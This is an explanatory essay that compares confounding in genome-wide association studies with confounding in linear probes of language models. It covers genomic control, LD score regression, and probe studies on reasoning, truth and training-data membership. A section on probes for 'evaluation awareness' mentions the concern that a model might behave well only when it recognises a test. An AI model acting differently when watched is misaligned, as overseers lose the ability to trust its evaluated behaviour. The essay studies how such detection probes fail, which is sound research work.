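# Correcting confounded associations in neural network representations with methods from statistical genetics

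## What is a confounded association, in genetics and in a model's representations?

A confounded association is a statistical link between two quantities that exists, wholly or partly, because a third quantity, the confounder, influences both. In genetics the usual confounder is ancestry. People whose ancestors lived in different places differ in their genes and also in diet, income, climate and medical care. A gene can therefore seem to affect a disease when it only indicates where a person's family comes from. Geneticists have spent about three decades developing ways to separate such false links from real ones.

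Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face a similar problem. To find where a network represents a concept, such as whether a statement is true, they search its internal activity for patterns that correlate with the concept. But a pattern they find may instead reflect the website the text came from, its language or its layout. If the two problems are alike enough, the genetic methods might work on networks too.

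### Variants, traits and genome-wide scans

A *variant* is a position in the genome where people differ. Most variants are single-letter changes in DNA, called SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms), and almost all common SNPs have two forms, or alleles. Chromosomes come in pairs, so a researcher can write a person's genotype at one SNP as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of a chosen allele. A *trait* is the outcome a study measures, such as height, blood pressure or whether a person has diabetes.

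A *genome-wide association study*, or GWAS, tests each of many variants for association with a trait, usually one at a time. Sul, Martin and Eskin (2018), in *Population structure in genetic studies*, write the test as a regression:

y = μ + βx + e

Here y is a person's trait value, μ the average, x the person's (rescaled) genotype at the variant, β the effect of the variant, and e everything else. The researcher estimates β, divides it by its standard error, and checks whether the result is further from zero than chance would explain. The researcher then repeats this for each variant across the genome.

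A scan of this size produces many chance results. A million tests at the customary 5% level should yield 50,000 significant variants even if none has any effect (Abdellaoui, 2026, *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, workshop slides). Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A variant that passes this threshold may still have no effect itself. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, which produces a correlation called *linkage disequilibrium*, so a significant variant marks a stretch of DNA in which something may affect the trait.

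The strict threshold guards against chance and does nothing about confounding. The test assumes that the left-out influences in e are independent from one person to the next, and that assumption fails when a sample mixes groups with different histories. *Population stratification* is the confounding that results. The essay *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* names two ingredients. Allele frequencies must differ between the groups, which they always do a little because people do not mate at random, and the groups' environments must differ in a way that shifts the trait. Take height in Europe, where northerners are taller. Even if the whole gap were environmental, a large enough GWAS would mark every allele that is slightly more common in the north as height-increasing. (Published work on height did go wrong in much this way.)

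Laboratory mice are an extreme case. Sul and colleagues tested 140,000 SNPs for association with body weight across 38 inbred strains, and nearly half of the SNPs came out as significant. Six of the strains were "wild-derived", and the other 32 were classical laboratory strains, which descend mostly from mice bred as pets and are much heavier. The two lineages evolved separately for a long time, so a great many SNPs have one allele in the classical strains and the other in the wild-derived strains. All of those SNPs have the same correlation with weight.

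In humans, one variant in the lactase gene, associated with the ability to digest milk in adulthood, ranges in frequency from 93.1% in Swedes to 2.9% in Sardinians, and average height also declines from north to south. *Demonstrating stratification in a European American population* reported a strong association between a lactase variant and height (p below 10⁻⁶) in a panel where standard checks on 178 SNPs had found no sign of stratification, and attributed the association "largely or completely" to ancestry. *Unappreciated subcontinental admixture in Europeans and European Americans* (Gouveia, Bentley and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the lactase gene in five American cohorts. Without adjustment, its variant was associated with height, LDL cholesterol and body mass index. Adjusting for ancestry, both across the whole genome and at the gene's own location, removed the associations with height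 and cholesterol but left a weak one with body mass index, a difference that could not be seen in the unadjusted results.

### Two groups of a thousand people

Suppose a study has 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 80% carry a certain genetic variant and 60% have a certain trait. In group B, 20% carry the variant and 20% have the trait. Within each group, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to have the trait.

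| | Trait | No trait | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, carriers | 480 | 320 | 60% |
| Group A, non-carriers | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Group B, carriers | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Group B, non-carriers | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| Pooled, carriers | 520 | 480 | 52% |
| Pooled, non-carriers | 280 | 720 | 28% |

A researcher who pools the groups sees the trait in 52% of carriers and 28% of non-carriers. The odds ratio, which divides the carriers' odds of having the trait by the non-carriers' odds, is (520 × 720) / (480 × 280), or about 2.8. If the pooled sample showed no association, 400 carriers would have the trait instead of 520. The chi-squared statistic squares the gap between the observed and expected counts in each cell, divides it by the expected count, and sums the results. Here it is 120, and about 30 is enough to pass the genome-wide threshold. But the odds ratio within group A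 is (480 × 80) / (320 × 120) = 1, and it is also 1 within group B.

The groups differ by 60 percentage points in how common the variant is and by 40 points in how common the trait is. The gap of 24 points between carriers and non-carriers is the product of these two differences (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). If either difference were zero, there would be no gap, so stratification requires both. Collecting more data would, if anything, make the problem worse, because with ten times as many people in the same proportions, the odds ratio stays at 2.8 and chi-squared rises to 1,200. If the trait had been more common in group B, the false association would have been in the opposite direction and could have cancelled a real effect of the variant.

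### Representations, concepts and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. This vector is the *representation* of the input at that layer. It has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and 768 in the older and smaller BERT. Researchers often use the vector at the last token of the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that the model has had access to every earlier token by that point, and that it computes the next word from this token's vector at the final layer.

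A *concept* is any property of a text that researchers can label, such as its truth, its sentiment or the grammatical category of a word. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's representation of the text. To train a probe, a researcher uses a labelling function to assign each text a value for the concept, then fits the classifier to these labels (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts that the concept is present when the total is positive. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers often treat that direction as the concept's location in the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the method's most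 productive years between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be extracted from a layer.

A single coordinate rarely matches a single concept, so some researchers work with *learned features* instead. A sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network, rewrites each representation as a sum of a few active features out of many thousands. Testing each feature for association with a concept is very similar to running a GWAS, and both can produce spurious associations by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that among thousands of candidates, many will appear to correlate with any target by luck alone.

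The same two-group table can describe texts instead of people. Source A is 1,000 posts from a discussion forum and source B is 1,000 newspaper articles. A learned feature is active on 80% of the posts and 20% of the articles. The concept label, for example "contains a false claim", applies to 60% of the posts and 20% of the articles, and within each source the feature and the label are independent. Pooled, 52% of the texts with the active feature contain a false claim, against 28% of the rest, and chi-squared is still 120. The feature might respond to informal spelling.

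A probe can combine many confounded features, which makes it more accurate than a test of one. The single feature gives an accuracy of 62%, barely above the 60% from always answering "no false claim". But suppose the representation has twenty features like it, independent of one another within each source. Together they identify the source almost without error, and a probe that answers "false claim" for every forum post and "no false claim" for every article is right 70% of the time. This probe has learned nothing about falsehood, since it gives the same answer for every text from the same source.

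### How far the likeness goes

| Genetics | Representations | In the two-group example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Text | 2,000 people, or 2,000 texts |
| Variant | Activation coordinate or learned feature | Carried by, or active in, 80% of A and 20% of B |
| Trait | Concept label | Present in 60% of A and 20% of B |
| Ancestry | Source, language or format | Group A or B |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Correlation between coordinates or features | Left out |

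The match in the fourth row is only approximate. In the example, both values of the label occur in both sources, so a researcher who knows the source can compare the two labels within each source. Text does not always allow such a comparison. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. Many words belong almost exclusively to one category, so a probe can recognise the word and infer the category from it. Here the confounder is the identity of the word, and the label hardly varies among occurrences of one word, which leaves little to compare.

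Three other differences matter more for whether a genetic method will work.

A GWAS tests variants one at a time, while a probe fits all coordinates jointly. If the two-source example had one more coordinate that recorded the source exactly, testing coordinates one at a time would flag both that coordinate and the feature. A joint linear regression would put all the weight on the source coordinate and none on the feature, since the feature adds nothing once the source is known. This removes the feature's false association, but the probe is as confounded as before and still scores 70%. Joint fitting also makes individual weights hard to interpret. If one coordinate holds the concept plus the length of the text, and another holds only the length, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it places a large weight on a coordinate that has nothing to do with the concept. Emneby, Yocum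 and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, cite a demonstration of this from brain imaging, where a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal.

Genetics and probing also tend to differ in whether variables outnumber samples. A genome has far more variants than most studies have people. The mouse study had 140,000 SNPs and 38 strains, and the reference panel that Gouveia and colleagues built had 104,414 SNPs and 1,216 people. With more variants than people, ordinary regression on all variants at once has no unique solution, so geneticists must test them singly or make further assumptions. An advantage of having so many variants is that ancestry leaves small traces in a very large number of them. Probing often has more samples than variables. Shen and colleagues had roughly 180,000 text samples for BERT's 768 coordinates, and Emneby and colleagues had 8,000 prompts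 for 4,096. Learned features can outnumber samples, as variants do in genetics. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied 16,384 features on 1,600 statements.

The remaining difference is time order. People inherit their DNA before their traits develop, and growing tall does not change it, so when a variant and a trait go together, a geneticist can rule out that the trait caused the variant. The association could still come from chance, confounding, bias in how people entered the study, or an effect of the variant or one of its neighbours. A network computes its activations from the text, and the concept label usually describes that same text. The activation therefore did not produce the label; both depend on the text and on its source, language and format. The useful question is which property of the text the activation tracks. Labels that describe what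 the model does afterwards are a partial exception. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a model's activations before it writes any code to predict whether the code will pass its tests. Here the activation does come before the outcome, as a gene does, but a confounder such as prompt length can still affect both.

Networks have a large practical advantage over people as subjects of study. A researcher can reword the text and recompute the activations, or change the activations directly and run the rest of the model, whereas a geneticist can't rerun a person's development with a different allele.

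### Encoding and use

Researchers easily confuse two questions when interpreting a probe result. The first is whether the representation *encodes* the concept, meaning that it carries information about the concept beyond what the source, language or format already supplies. The second is whether the model *uses* that information to produce its output. Removing confounding helps answer the first question. If the feature in the two-source example had predicted false claims among forum posts alone and among newspaper articles alone, the source could not explain the link, but later layers might still ignore the feature.

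Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and interventions to confirm them. Probe scores are also a limited measure of what a network encodes. Shen and colleagues could recover the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they argue that these figures don't establish which of the two shapes the representation more. Their own method instead predicts activations from labelled properties of the input, so it can adjust for several correlated properties at once. They state that this method is still observational and cannot establish what the model does with the information. The same limit applies to any correction from genetics that only re-analyses recorded activations.

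Emneby and colleagues show that a direction can encode a variable accurately without the model using it, even when there is no obvious confounder. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century and fitted linear probes for birth year at the eighth layer. To test a probe's direction, they replaced one person's activation along it with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, with a squared error of 0.067 on a scale where the years have variance 1. Swapping activations along its direction had no effect on the error against the second person's decade, which stayed at 13.7. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, fitted the years less well (0.25) but cut the intervention error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction optimised for the effect of the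 swap.

Emneby and colleagues explain this mathematically. Along each principal component, an axis of variation uncorrelated with the others, the least-squares weight equals the covariance with the target divided by the variance of the activations. An axis with no true relation to birth year still shows a small covariance in any finite sample. Its typical size is σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activation and the target and n is the number of prompts. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f / (σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero. The probe therefore gives large weights to directions in which the activations barely vary. The 0.067 should be discounted somewhat, since the researchers measured it on the same prompts they had used for fitting. But sampling noise cannot be the full explanation. In a toy transformer, they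 enumerated every possible input of up to eight symbols, which leaves no sampling noise, and the least-squares probe still decoded almost perfectly and failed the intervention test.

Tiwari and colleagues measured the overlap between the features a probe reads and those a model relies on. They used a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the model's 16,384 learned features twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two top-200 lists shared 22 features, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they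 chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the ordering seems more reliable than the size of the gap.

Intervening on a feature can also fail to reveal a confounded association. Suppose a model has learned to distrust forum posts, and a researcher edits the feature that marks them. The model's judgments of truth will change, which shows that the model uses the feature, but the feature still encodes the source of the text rather than its truth.

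## What have probes of language models been found to pick up by mistake?

Researchers have documented several real probes with the same fault as the one in the invented example of forum posts and newspaper articles. They were meant to detect which kind of reasoning a model was doing, whether it recognised a test, or whether a text came from its training data. In each case, a simpler property of the text could predict the label.

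### Reasoning type and the source of the question

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) differently. They took 250 questions each from the benchmarks LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, so recognising the benchmark would be enough for a perfect score. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100%.

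The researchers then tried *residualisation*. They fitted a regression to predict the activations from three confounders (the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response) and subtracted the prediction. A new probe on the remainder scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explains the whole separation.

That conclusion is too strong, because source and reasoning type are the same variable in this dataset, so subtracting what the source predicts also subtracts what the reasoning type predicts. The probe's accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did represent the three types separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a milder version that omits the source to future work. Neither the 100% nor the 33.5% is therefore evidence about whether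 the model represents reasoning types.

In another of their checks, the probe stayed nearly perfect on the two benchmarks that both have four answer options, so the number of options cannot fully explain its accuracy. They also shifted the activations from one type's average towards another's while the model answered questions it had got wrong before. It then got 40% right, against 31.7% with random shifts of the same size. The difference was not significant (p = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 questions and could have detected only a large effect.

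### Recognising a test

Safety researchers want to know whether models can tell a test from ordinary use, since a model that can might behave well only when tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues built probes for this distinction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Each probe direction was the difference between the average activations in two contrasting sets of prompts. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random test prompt gets a higher score than a random ordinary one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

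The probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose for further work scored 0.816 on a public set of test and deployment prompts. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. They took these gaps as evidence that the probe was not exploiting a spurious correlation. The probe also transferred to other datasets and classified 37% to 100% of the prompts in four deception evaluations as tests.

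The baselines were too weak to support that inference. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier only on word counts from the same prompt set, and it scored 0.993. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so words like "choices" and "write" reveal the label. The classifier was trained on the set's own labels and the probe was not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But almost any direction that tracks format will score well on such a set. Transfer to new data is also weak evidence, because the new test prompts mostly look like benchmarks and the new deployment prompts like chats.

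*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four groups of prompts, including user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Benchmark questions were originally about twice as long as user requests, so Devbunova matched the two groups' lengths. The table gives the share of each group that a probe at layer 24 classified as a test.

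| Prompts | Purpose | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and unaltered user requests, and its predictions followed the format in every row. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone while keeping their layout had almost no effect, so the probe responds more to structure than to style.

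Devbunova interprets the last column as a sign that a probe can learn the real concept once format no longer predicts the label. The second probe could instead be recognising one collection of chatbot conversations, which supplied all the ordinary-use prompts and none of the test prompts. It also classified none of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests, which would be surprising if it had learned to recognise tests.

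Probes can also pick up the wording of their training prompts. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and used all 36 pairings with the same tasks. Two directions built with the same pairing, but from different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Directions built with different pairings had a similarity of only 0.37.

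Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Four models is a very small sample, but the correlation was also positive in some cases and negative in others in two other model families. Noël scrambled the labels used to derive a set of published probe directions, and the resulting meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

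Probes built from carefully matched prompt pairs may still pick up confounds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 prompt pairs matched in style, length and topic, and tested on four separate datasets. Because of this matching, format is unlikely to explain the probe's direction. But the test-like prompts explicitly mention a benchmark or a test, so the direction may still depend on the wording of those mentions.

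One published result did hold up in Noël's reanalysis. An earlier study of 15 models had found a correlation of 0.60 between model size and probe score. Subtracting the advantage of picking the best of many layers lowered the correlation only to 0.56. Noël could not apply the scrambled-label check to those models, so wording remains a possible explanation.

### Training data and dates

*Membership inference* means trying to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers rarely have a random sample of texts left out of training, so they often use newer texts instead. In the dataset WikiMIA, for example, the members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from 2023 onward.

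In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested whether "blind" classifiers, which use the text but not the model, could identify members (texts in the model's training data). These classifiers beat the best published methods on eight datasets, most of them split by date. On WikiMIA, at a 5% false positive rate, the best method with access to a model identified 43.2% of members. A rule based only on dates in the text identified 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%.

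Narrowing the time gap did not fix the problem. Das and colleagues compared research preprints from February 2023 with others from March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term tied to a conference deadline that month. Topic words can also mislead independently of dates. On book excerpts, the blind AUROC was 0.914, and it fell to 0.803 when no author appeared in both the training and test data.

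Probes on activations have the same problem. In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Pythia and GPT-Neo, two families of open models whose training data is public. (They call the probes linear but implement them as small neural networks.) On WikiMIA, the probes' AUROC was 0.99, barely above the 0.987 they list for a blind classifier. On another date-split set of Wikipedia articles, the probe scored 0.93 and the blind classifier 0.799. That gap might reflect traces of training, but activations probably also carry more information about a text's topic and period than word counts do, so a probe can beat a blind classifier just by detecting dates better.

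Their results on texts from the same source are more informative. Here a filter discards non-members that share too many word sequences with the training text, so a stricter filter leaves non-members whose wording differs more from the members'. With the same model, the largest Pythia, the probe's score on biomedical articles rose from 0.58 under the loosest filter to 0.98 under the strictest.

Newer benchmarks remove the differences between the two groups first:

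- *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reports a text-only AUROC of about 0.95 when members and non-members came from different corpora, and 0.48 to 0.54 when they came from the same one.
- *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts that Pythia models saw before a certain training step with texts scheduled for later. Blind classifiers found no signal, and no existing method had an AUROC significantly above chance on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.
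- Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched the two groups on text quality, date and wording where they could. The blind classifier fell to 0.50, while the best methods still averaged 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups shifted the scores by up to 0.42.

The last two benchmarks mostly test methods that use a model's output probabilities, not its activations, so their results are only indirect evidence about probes. The results suggest that a real membership signal exists but is much smaller than it appeared in date-split data.

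*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence for membership probes. Its probe of Qwen2-7B reached 0.78 on a harder date-split set, well above the paper's blind baseline. The paper also used a probe trained on shuffled labels as a further control. But the members and non-members still differed in date. On two sets of conversations where the non-members were held out from the training mix, probes of another model, Tulu3, peaked at only about 0.55 and 0.61.

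Dai and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment, using the model's prediction error instead of a probe. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on some maths problems and withheld comparable ones. The AUROC for distinguishing the two groups was 0.491 before fine-tuning, 0.661 after one pass through the problems and 0.908 after two. The score before fine-tuning rules out a pre-existing difference between the groups that would itself produce the signal, so membership in the training set explains the result here.

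### Features that only the probe reads

A probe can also go wrong without a confounder, by using features that the model doesn't rely on. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B that did this. Removing the features that only the probe relied on shifted its score by 24%, while removing the features it shared with the model shifted it by 5%.

Part of the mismatch comes from looking at weights alone, since a large weight matters little if the feature is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered how active each feature was, removing the top 16 features changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% when they removed the 16 that lined up best with the probe's weights.

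Even the shared features may not represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and the answers became no more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues explain that removing the features takes away evidence for "True", but a general tendency to answer "True" would produce the same pattern.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the features a toxicity probe relied on were more sharply separated from those the output relied on. Removing the probe-only features cut the probe's toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next word. Removing the output-only features always changed the next word but lowered the score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for truth, where removing the probe-only features changed the next word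 in a quarter of cases.

Neither study tested whether the probe-only features track something like format or source. These features could equally be accurate signs of toxicity or truth that the model does not use to predict the next word.

### The confounders by kind

Corrections depend on whether researchers had a label for the confounder from the start or discovered it later, so the table sorts the cases that way.

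| Confounder | Case | Labelled in advance or found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Three benchmarks for three types of reasoning (Sahoo and colleagues) | Labelled in advance |
| Format | Benchmark layout in probes for recognising a test (Devbunova) | Suspected in existing datasets, then labelled in a new one |
| Prompt wording | 36 ways to contrast a test with ordinary use (Noël) | Found afterwards |
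| Length | Prompt length as a baseline (Nguyen and colleagues) | Measurable in advance from any text |
| Date | Old members and new non-members (Das and colleagues) | Known in advance, since it defined the groups |
| Topic | "GPT-4" and book-specific words (Das and colleagues) | Found afterwards |
| Difficulty | Unequal accuracy across benchmarks (Sahoo and colleagues) | Measured, but not adjusted for |

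A label helps only if the confounder and the concept vary separately, and they did not across the three reasoning benchmarks or in WikiMIA. Format was easier to handle because Devbunova could rewrite prompts to create the missing combinations.

The strength of a confounder also varies with the dataset. Length was a weak predictor in the test-recognition prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Noël found that length alone reached an AUROC of 0.799 in a dataset of harmful and harmless instructions used to study when models refuse requests.

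Words that reveal a difference in topic are harder to list in advance, because they depend on what was in the news or in a particular book. Das and colleagues found them by searching for words much more common in one group than in the other.

The evidence that probes pick up question difficulty is weaker. Qwen3-14B answered 93.6% of the ARC questions correctly but only 73.2% of the LogiQA questions, so a probe could have separated the two benchmarks partly by how difficult the questions were for the model. Sahoo and colleagues did not test this, and their design could not separate difficulty from any other difference between the benchmarks.

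## How can confounding be detected across thousands of associations at once?

It is hard to judge whether an association is real from one result alone, but a researcher who tests a million variants can also look at the other 999,999 results. If most variants are unrelated to the trait, most test statistics should look like chance. If the statistics are high overall, something else is affecting them. This check doesn't require a label for the confounder, so it could be useful for probes, where researchers discover some confounders, such as topic words, only afterwards.

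### The quantile-quantile plot and genomic control

Geneticists usually start with a quantile-quantile (QQ) plot. They sort the p-values of all the variants and plot each one against the value expected at its rank if no variant had any effect. Among a million variants, the smallest p-value should be around one in a million and the thousandth smallest around one in a thousand. If only a few variants matter, the points follow the diagonal until they bend away from it at the smallest p-values. Stratification affects nearly every variant a little, so the points leave the diagonal early and stay above it.

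*Genomic control*, which Devlin and Roeder introduced in 1999, summarises the plot in one number, the inflation factor λ. The chi-squared statistic of a variant with no effect has a median of about 0.455, and λ is the median of the observed statistics divided by 0.455 (Singh, Southam and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting for Genomic Inflation Leads to Loss of Power*). To correct for the inflation, the researcher divides every statistic by λ.

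In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of group A and 20% of group B have the trait. Suppose about half of the sample carries each variant, no variant affects the trait, and carrier rates differ between the groups by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Chance alone gives an average chi-squared of 1. Stratification adds the sample size times two squared correlations, one between variant and group (0.0025 on average) and one between group and trait (0.167). The product is 2,000 × 0.0025 × 0.167 = 0.83, which raises the average to 1.83. The median rises by the same factor, from 0.455 to 0.83, so λ is 1.83.

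Suppose the data also include two unusual variants. One is the false association from the original table, with a chi-squared of 120. The other has a real effect and a chi-squared of 50. Dividing by 1.83 gives 65 and 27. The genome-wide threshold is about 30, so the false association is still significant and the real one no longer is.

Genomic control divides every statistic by the same number, so it can't move a real association above a false one in the ranking. It works best when stratification affects all variants by similar amounts. A correction based on the typical variant would be much too small for the lactase variant, which is common in Sweden and rare in Sardinia.

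For most other variants, the correction can be too large. Zhang, Wang and Deng (2008), in *Comparison of Population-Based Association Study Methods Correcting for Population Stratification*, simulated studies of 600 patients and 600 controls drawn from a European and a West African population. λ averaged 1.04 when patients and controls had the same share of West Africans, 2.85 when the shares were 35% and 25%, and 11.9 when they were 50% and 10%. At the higher values of λ, genomic control found far fewer of the real effects than a method based on principal components. *On the impact of relatedness on SNP association analysis* finds a similar loss when the inflation comes from relatives in the sample. The false positive rate stays correct, but power falls so quickly that the paper advises against genomic control when λ exceeds 1.05.

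### Why real effects also raise λ

The calculation assumes that the median variant has no association with the trait, which is a poor assumption for traits such as height that have thousands of genetic causes. Each cause also raises the statistics of its neighbours through linkage disequilibrium, so a large part of the genome can have a weak but real association. *Genomic inflation factors under polygenic inheritance* (2011) showed that λ can then be well above 1 without any stratification. In this case, λ depends on the number of causes, the sample size, the pattern of linkage disequilibrium and the trait's heritability (the share of its variation due to genetic differences).

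Singh and colleagues measured how many associations genomic control removes in three successive studies of type 2 diabetes in people of European ancestry, the largest with 242,283 patients and about 1.6 million controls. On a shared set of 10 million variants, λ was 1.39 in the first study, 1.40 in the second and 1.68 in the largest. They applied genomic control to the first study and checked its significant variants against the second. Of the 18,266 associations that the second study confirmed, 8,359 were no longer significant after the correction. The largest study recovered 8,015 of those. Across all their comparisons, genomic control removed up to 39.7% of the independent regions of DNA linked to diabetes.

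The largest study includes everyone from the two smaller ones, so some of this confirmation is automatic. Most of the contributing studies had also been corrected individually, which left few false positives for a second correction to remove. Even so, a λ of 1.4 in a large study of a complex disease is clearly not good evidence of confounding.

### Linkage disequilibrium score regression

*LD Score Regression Distinguishes Confounding from Polygenicity in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Bulik-Sullivan, Loh and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to separate inflation caused by real effects from inflation caused by stratification. A variant correlated with many of its neighbours is more likely to be near a real cause, so real effects should raise its statistic more than that of a variant correlated with few. Stratification should raise both statistics equally.

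The *LD score* of a variant, l, is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it, itself included. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* describes it as a variant's "friendliness". The expected chi-squared statistic is:

E[χ²] = N·h²·l/M + N·a + 1

N is the number of people in the study, h² is the heritability, M is the number of variants, and a is the average contribution of confounding per person.

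The first term arises because variants are tested one at a time. When the trait and all the genotypes are scaled to variance 1, a variant's measured effect is its own effect plus each neighbour's effect multiplied by the correlation between the two. If the true effects are independent random draws, each with variance h²/M, the variances add up, and the expected square of the measured effect is h²/M times the sum of squared correlations, l. Chi-squared is roughly N times the squared estimate, so real effects contribute N·h²·l/M. Sampling error contributes 1, and confounding contributes N·a, which was 0.83 in the two-group example.

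Only the first term depends on l. Suppose a study has 50,000 people, a million variants and a heritability of 0.4, so that N·h²/M is 0.02. Suppose also that N·a is 0.1. Variants with a score of 10 should average 0.2 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.3, and variants with a score of 100 should average 3.1. The line through these points has a slope of 0.02, which reflects real effects, and an intercept of 1.1, of which 0.1 comes from confounding.

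Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues tested the method on simulated traits. In one simulation, stratification caused all the inflation, and in another, real effects at 0.1% of variants did. The QQ plots looked the same and λ was 1.32 in both simulations, but the intercept was 1.30 with stratification and 1.006 with real effects. They also simulated traits with both stratification and real effects, using genotypes from about 22,000 Europeans and placing all the causal variants on the first half of each chromosome. On the second halves, where only stratification could cause inflation, the mean chi-squared was approximately equal to the intercept.

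When applied to published studies, the method attributes most of the inflation to real effects. The share due to confounding is (intercept − 1) divided by (mean chi-squared − 1). The table shows two traits from the 2015 paper and two from later papers. *Genome-wide analysis in over 1 million individuals of European ancestry* covers blood pressure, and *Genomic Structural Equation Modeling Reveals Cardiovascular‐Kidney‐Metabolic Syndrome Genetic Architecture* covers a combined measure of heart, kidney and metabolic disease.

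| Trait | λ | Intercept | Share of inflation attributed to confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 1.48 | 1.07 | 11% |
| Height | 1.48 | 1.15 | 19% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 1.82 | 1.23 | 9% |
| Heart, kidney and metabolic disease | 1.59 | 1.02 | 2% |

Some researchers also divide their statistics by the intercept instead of λ. In the diabetes studies the intercept was about 1.09, and Singh and colleagues found that this milder correction still removed up to 25.2% of the independent regions. This correction leaves the ranking of variants unchanged. The regression estimates how much confounding a whole study contains, but it can't identify which associations are false.

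### Why stratification should not follow the LD score

The method requires stratification to be unrelated to the LD score. This is justified by *genetic drift*, the random change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next. When two populations separate, drift moves their frequencies apart at every variant, and the expected size of the change doesn't depend on how many correlated neighbours a variant has.

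Natural selection can make population differences correlate with LD scores. When selection favours or removes an allele, it also changes the frequencies of neighbouring variants, which can affect both how much populations differ at those variants and how strongly the variants are correlated. If population differences were larger at variants with high LD scores, some stratification would appear in the slope, and the intercept would be too low. Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues checked real European samples and found correlations of only about 0.00001 to 0.0001 between the LD score and the size of the population difference. In their simulations of pure stratification, the slope was still slightly above zero.

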